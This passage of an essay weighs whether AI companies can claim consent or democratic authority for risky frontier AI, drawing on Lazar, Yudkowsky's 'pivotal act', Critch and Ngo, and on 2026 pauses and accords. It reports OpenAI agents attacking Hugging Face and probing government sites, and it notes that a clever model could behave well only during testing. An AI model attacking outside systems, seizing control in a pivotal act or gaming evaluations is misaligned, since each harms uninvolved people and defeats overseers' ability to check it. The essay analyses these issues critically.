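AI companies can't justify risking everyone's lives by pointing out that millions of people freely choose their products, because those customers can't accept a risk of death on behalf of people who never signed up. Lazar also argues that if enough other people say yes to something, its effects reach even those who say no. A customer's own yes therefore shows only that they would rather have the small benefits than endure the effects without them.

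Companies can also say that they obey the law, and that elected governments could stop them but haven't. This is true, and it puts much of the blame on governments. But failing to forbid something is weaker than authorising it, and Lazar argues that an institution's approval seems morally irrelevant to people who aren't members of it. Even with an explicit vote, the US Congress couldn't accept the danger on behalf of people in India.

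The companies also help shape the laws they obey. Anthropic's position, as stated by Amodei, is that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Such legislation would let the public see what companies are doing but would not give it a way to refuse. In 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, warned that a New York safety bill could endanger smaller companies by imposing multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations. The bill's sponsor answered that it covered only developers who spent more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs. If a company's excuse for building dangerous AI rests partly on its influence over legislation, the excuse should be judged partly by how the company uses that influence.

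Lazar asks on what basis AI companies can consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, find no good answer. They think a board of directors can't represent the societies that such AI would transform, however public-spirited its members are. Some companies have invited the public to suggest how their models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but deny that it amounts to democratic control, because the companies still decide which questions are open. Anthropic, for example, wrote *Claude’s Constitution*, the final authority on the company's vision for its model.

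The companies' best reply returns to the comparison with a surgeon. If a careful company really does lower the total risk, each person alive is safer with it than without it. It sacrifices nobody for the sake of the rest, and this makes it morally different from an attacker who kills a programmer. The defender in the online debate made the surgeon comparison, and the opponent answered that a surgeon who operates on someone without asking does wrong even when the odds are good. That answer seems right wherever asking is possible, and the companies have had years to ask the public. Unlike the surgeon, they also helped to cause the problem they are trying to treat.

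The opponent also argued that the rule against racing towards extinction has no exception for people who expect to race more safely, just as nobody may try to murder Bob by a method slightly less likely to work because several other people are already planning to murder him. The defender replied that Bob lives if his would-be murderer does nothing, whereas humanity may die even if Anthropic does nothing. The defender added that few people think a country must give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

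The murder comparison holds if one more builder adds to the danger, but not if a careful builder replaces a reckless one and lowers the danger overall. Judging which is true requires guesses about *w*, *R*, *S* and *a*, and the people making them have fortunes that depend on the answer. Anyone who takes Yudkowsky's warning about corrupted hardware seriously should want somebody other than the company to make those guesses.

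### The pivotal act

Building the first superintelligence safely doesn't remove the danger if the company's rivals carry on. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky expected that two years after the leading developer gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too, and that ever weaker organisations would follow. He concluded that the leader needs a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that prevents anyone else from building an AI that kills everybody.

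His usual example is destroying advanced chips everywhere. He says he doesn't advocate this, but uses it to show how powerful an AI would have to be for the task. He also says no mild version exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't stop the other projects. He compares such an AI to a sponge, which is safe but can't prevent anything.

The treaty he defends in 2026 would have governments, rather than a company, stop the other projects, so someone can agree with him about the danger without wanting any company to attempt a pivotal act.

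Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had objected to the idea in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. He agrees that a later project would probably cause extinction if the world let it continue, but he denies that the first successful developer must therefore shut down the rest by force. He argues that well before a company has an AI that could do this, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those people can then help bring in regulation.

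Much of Critch's case concerns the harm a company does merely by planning such an act. It has to hire people who can tolerate an aggressive stance towards everyone else, and these people will struggle to cooperate with other organisations. As the company grows, its staff begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. People who leave carry the plan to rival companies, which then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to avoid losing. If the company does obtain a powerful AI, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them.

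Critch offers these as predictions, without data, though they fit well with how distrust has led to the founding of one AI company after another. He thinks humanity should develop the means to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but that AI developers are the wrong people to do it. This is Lazar's "who" question, which Critch reaches mainly by considering consequences.

One commenter answered that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." On this view, people who favour pivotal acts are just more pessimistic than Critch about convincing bodies such as the United Nations, and haven't made a logical mistake. The commenter is right that Critch's approach depends on institutions responding to evidence, which they may not do. But pessimism about governments is no reason to expect a pivotal act to succeed, since a company would have to build an extraordinarily powerful AI, control it on the first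 attempt and use it against armed states.

Another commenter disliked Critch's phrase "legitimate global regulatory efforts". The commenter pointed out that saying a home-made COVID test isn't legitimate blurs together whether it works, whether it is harmful and whether a regulator has approved it. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback and changed the wording to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors". The complaint is a good one, because calling a pivotal act "illegitimate" is useful only when the critic says what is missing, which here is the agreement of the people on whom the company would impose its decision.

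The word "act" is also misleading, because destroying chips would not destroy the knowledge of how to build dangerous AI. Whoever stopped the other projects would have to keep stopping them, perhaps for generations. In effect, the company would become an unelected world government enforcing a single policy. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the sequel to his essay, Critch proposes that many people and institutions bring about the change through smaller acts. He accepts that this takes more coordination, but thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

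### Safety as a bid for power

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, extended this worry to the whole field in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, try to shape the values of AI systems, and favour people who share their concerns when awarding jobs and grants. Every movement does some of this, but Ngo thinks this one does more, because its members judge actions by their consequences, feel that time is short, and concentrate on elites.

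Outsiders can't check anyone's motives, so they look at who would gain power, and they resist. Ngo's examples are hostile journalism, criticism of billionaire funding, and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI. He recommends work that informs the public or keeps power from becoming too concentrated. He also recommends that people think less in terms of it being their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because those who think this way try to control others, provoke resistance, grow more worried, and seek still more control.

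Ngo recommends such work because people are less likely to see it as a grab for power, so his advice is partly about perceived legitimacy. Mechanisms that actually prevent concentration of power would also protect people who never notice them. He says that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too, but he spends little time on them, which is a large omission for someone employed by one. A later commenter thought he had underrated American party politics, and that AI safety would become a partisan issue as more voters cared about it, however modestly its advocates behaved. Modest behaviour would still give opponents fewer valid complaints.

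### Pauses and promises in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and had not agreed to take that risk. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In late September, after further incidents, it stopped training its latest models. It said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

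These pauses slightly weaken the claim that no company can risk stopping. The first was short and partial, and nobody has seen how rivals would respond if a leading company stopped for years.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, bears more directly on the argument for building first. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026) reports that Amodei called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that companies need to pace the frontier, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". If the heads of three competing companies would all prefer to go slower, "it is coming anyway" describes their failure to agree, and a law that bound all of them could solve part of that problem. However, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied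 a few days later that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and an American law wouldn't bind foreign developers.

A company needs nobody's authority to pause, because pausing imposes no new danger on anyone, even if some people lose by waiting for the benefits. Authority becomes an issue when the company resumes, and OpenAI made resuming depend on its own confidence.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outsiders who can see inside a company may catch dangers that its staff miss or prefer to ignore, but their presence does not give the company a right to proceed. If the company chooses the evaluators, decides what they may see and can dismiss them, they have no more authority than Lazar thinks Facebook's Oversight Board has.

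Evaluation has limits even as reassurance. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests covers every situation in which a model will be used, that a clever enough model could behave well only during testing, and that testers expose themselves to the model before anyone knows whether it is safe. An evaluator would come closer to giving a company the authority to take risks for everyone if a legislature had created the post, the evaluator could block a release, and the findings were public. People could then challenge both the company and the evaluator.

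President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Because an elected president took part, it has better public standing than a promise the companies made among themselves. But it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Congress didn't pass it. If a signatory decided that a rival was getting too far ahead, the accord would give the public grounds to complain but no way to stop the company.

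Such promises will come under commercial pressure. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a decision to slow down may cost outside shareholders money. Lazar and Pascal predicted that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into an AI company, their financial interests will determine its agenda, whatever its corporate structure. An executive who wants to slow down therefore has a selfish reason, as well as a moral one, to ask for a binding law, which would let the company do so without losing business to competitors.
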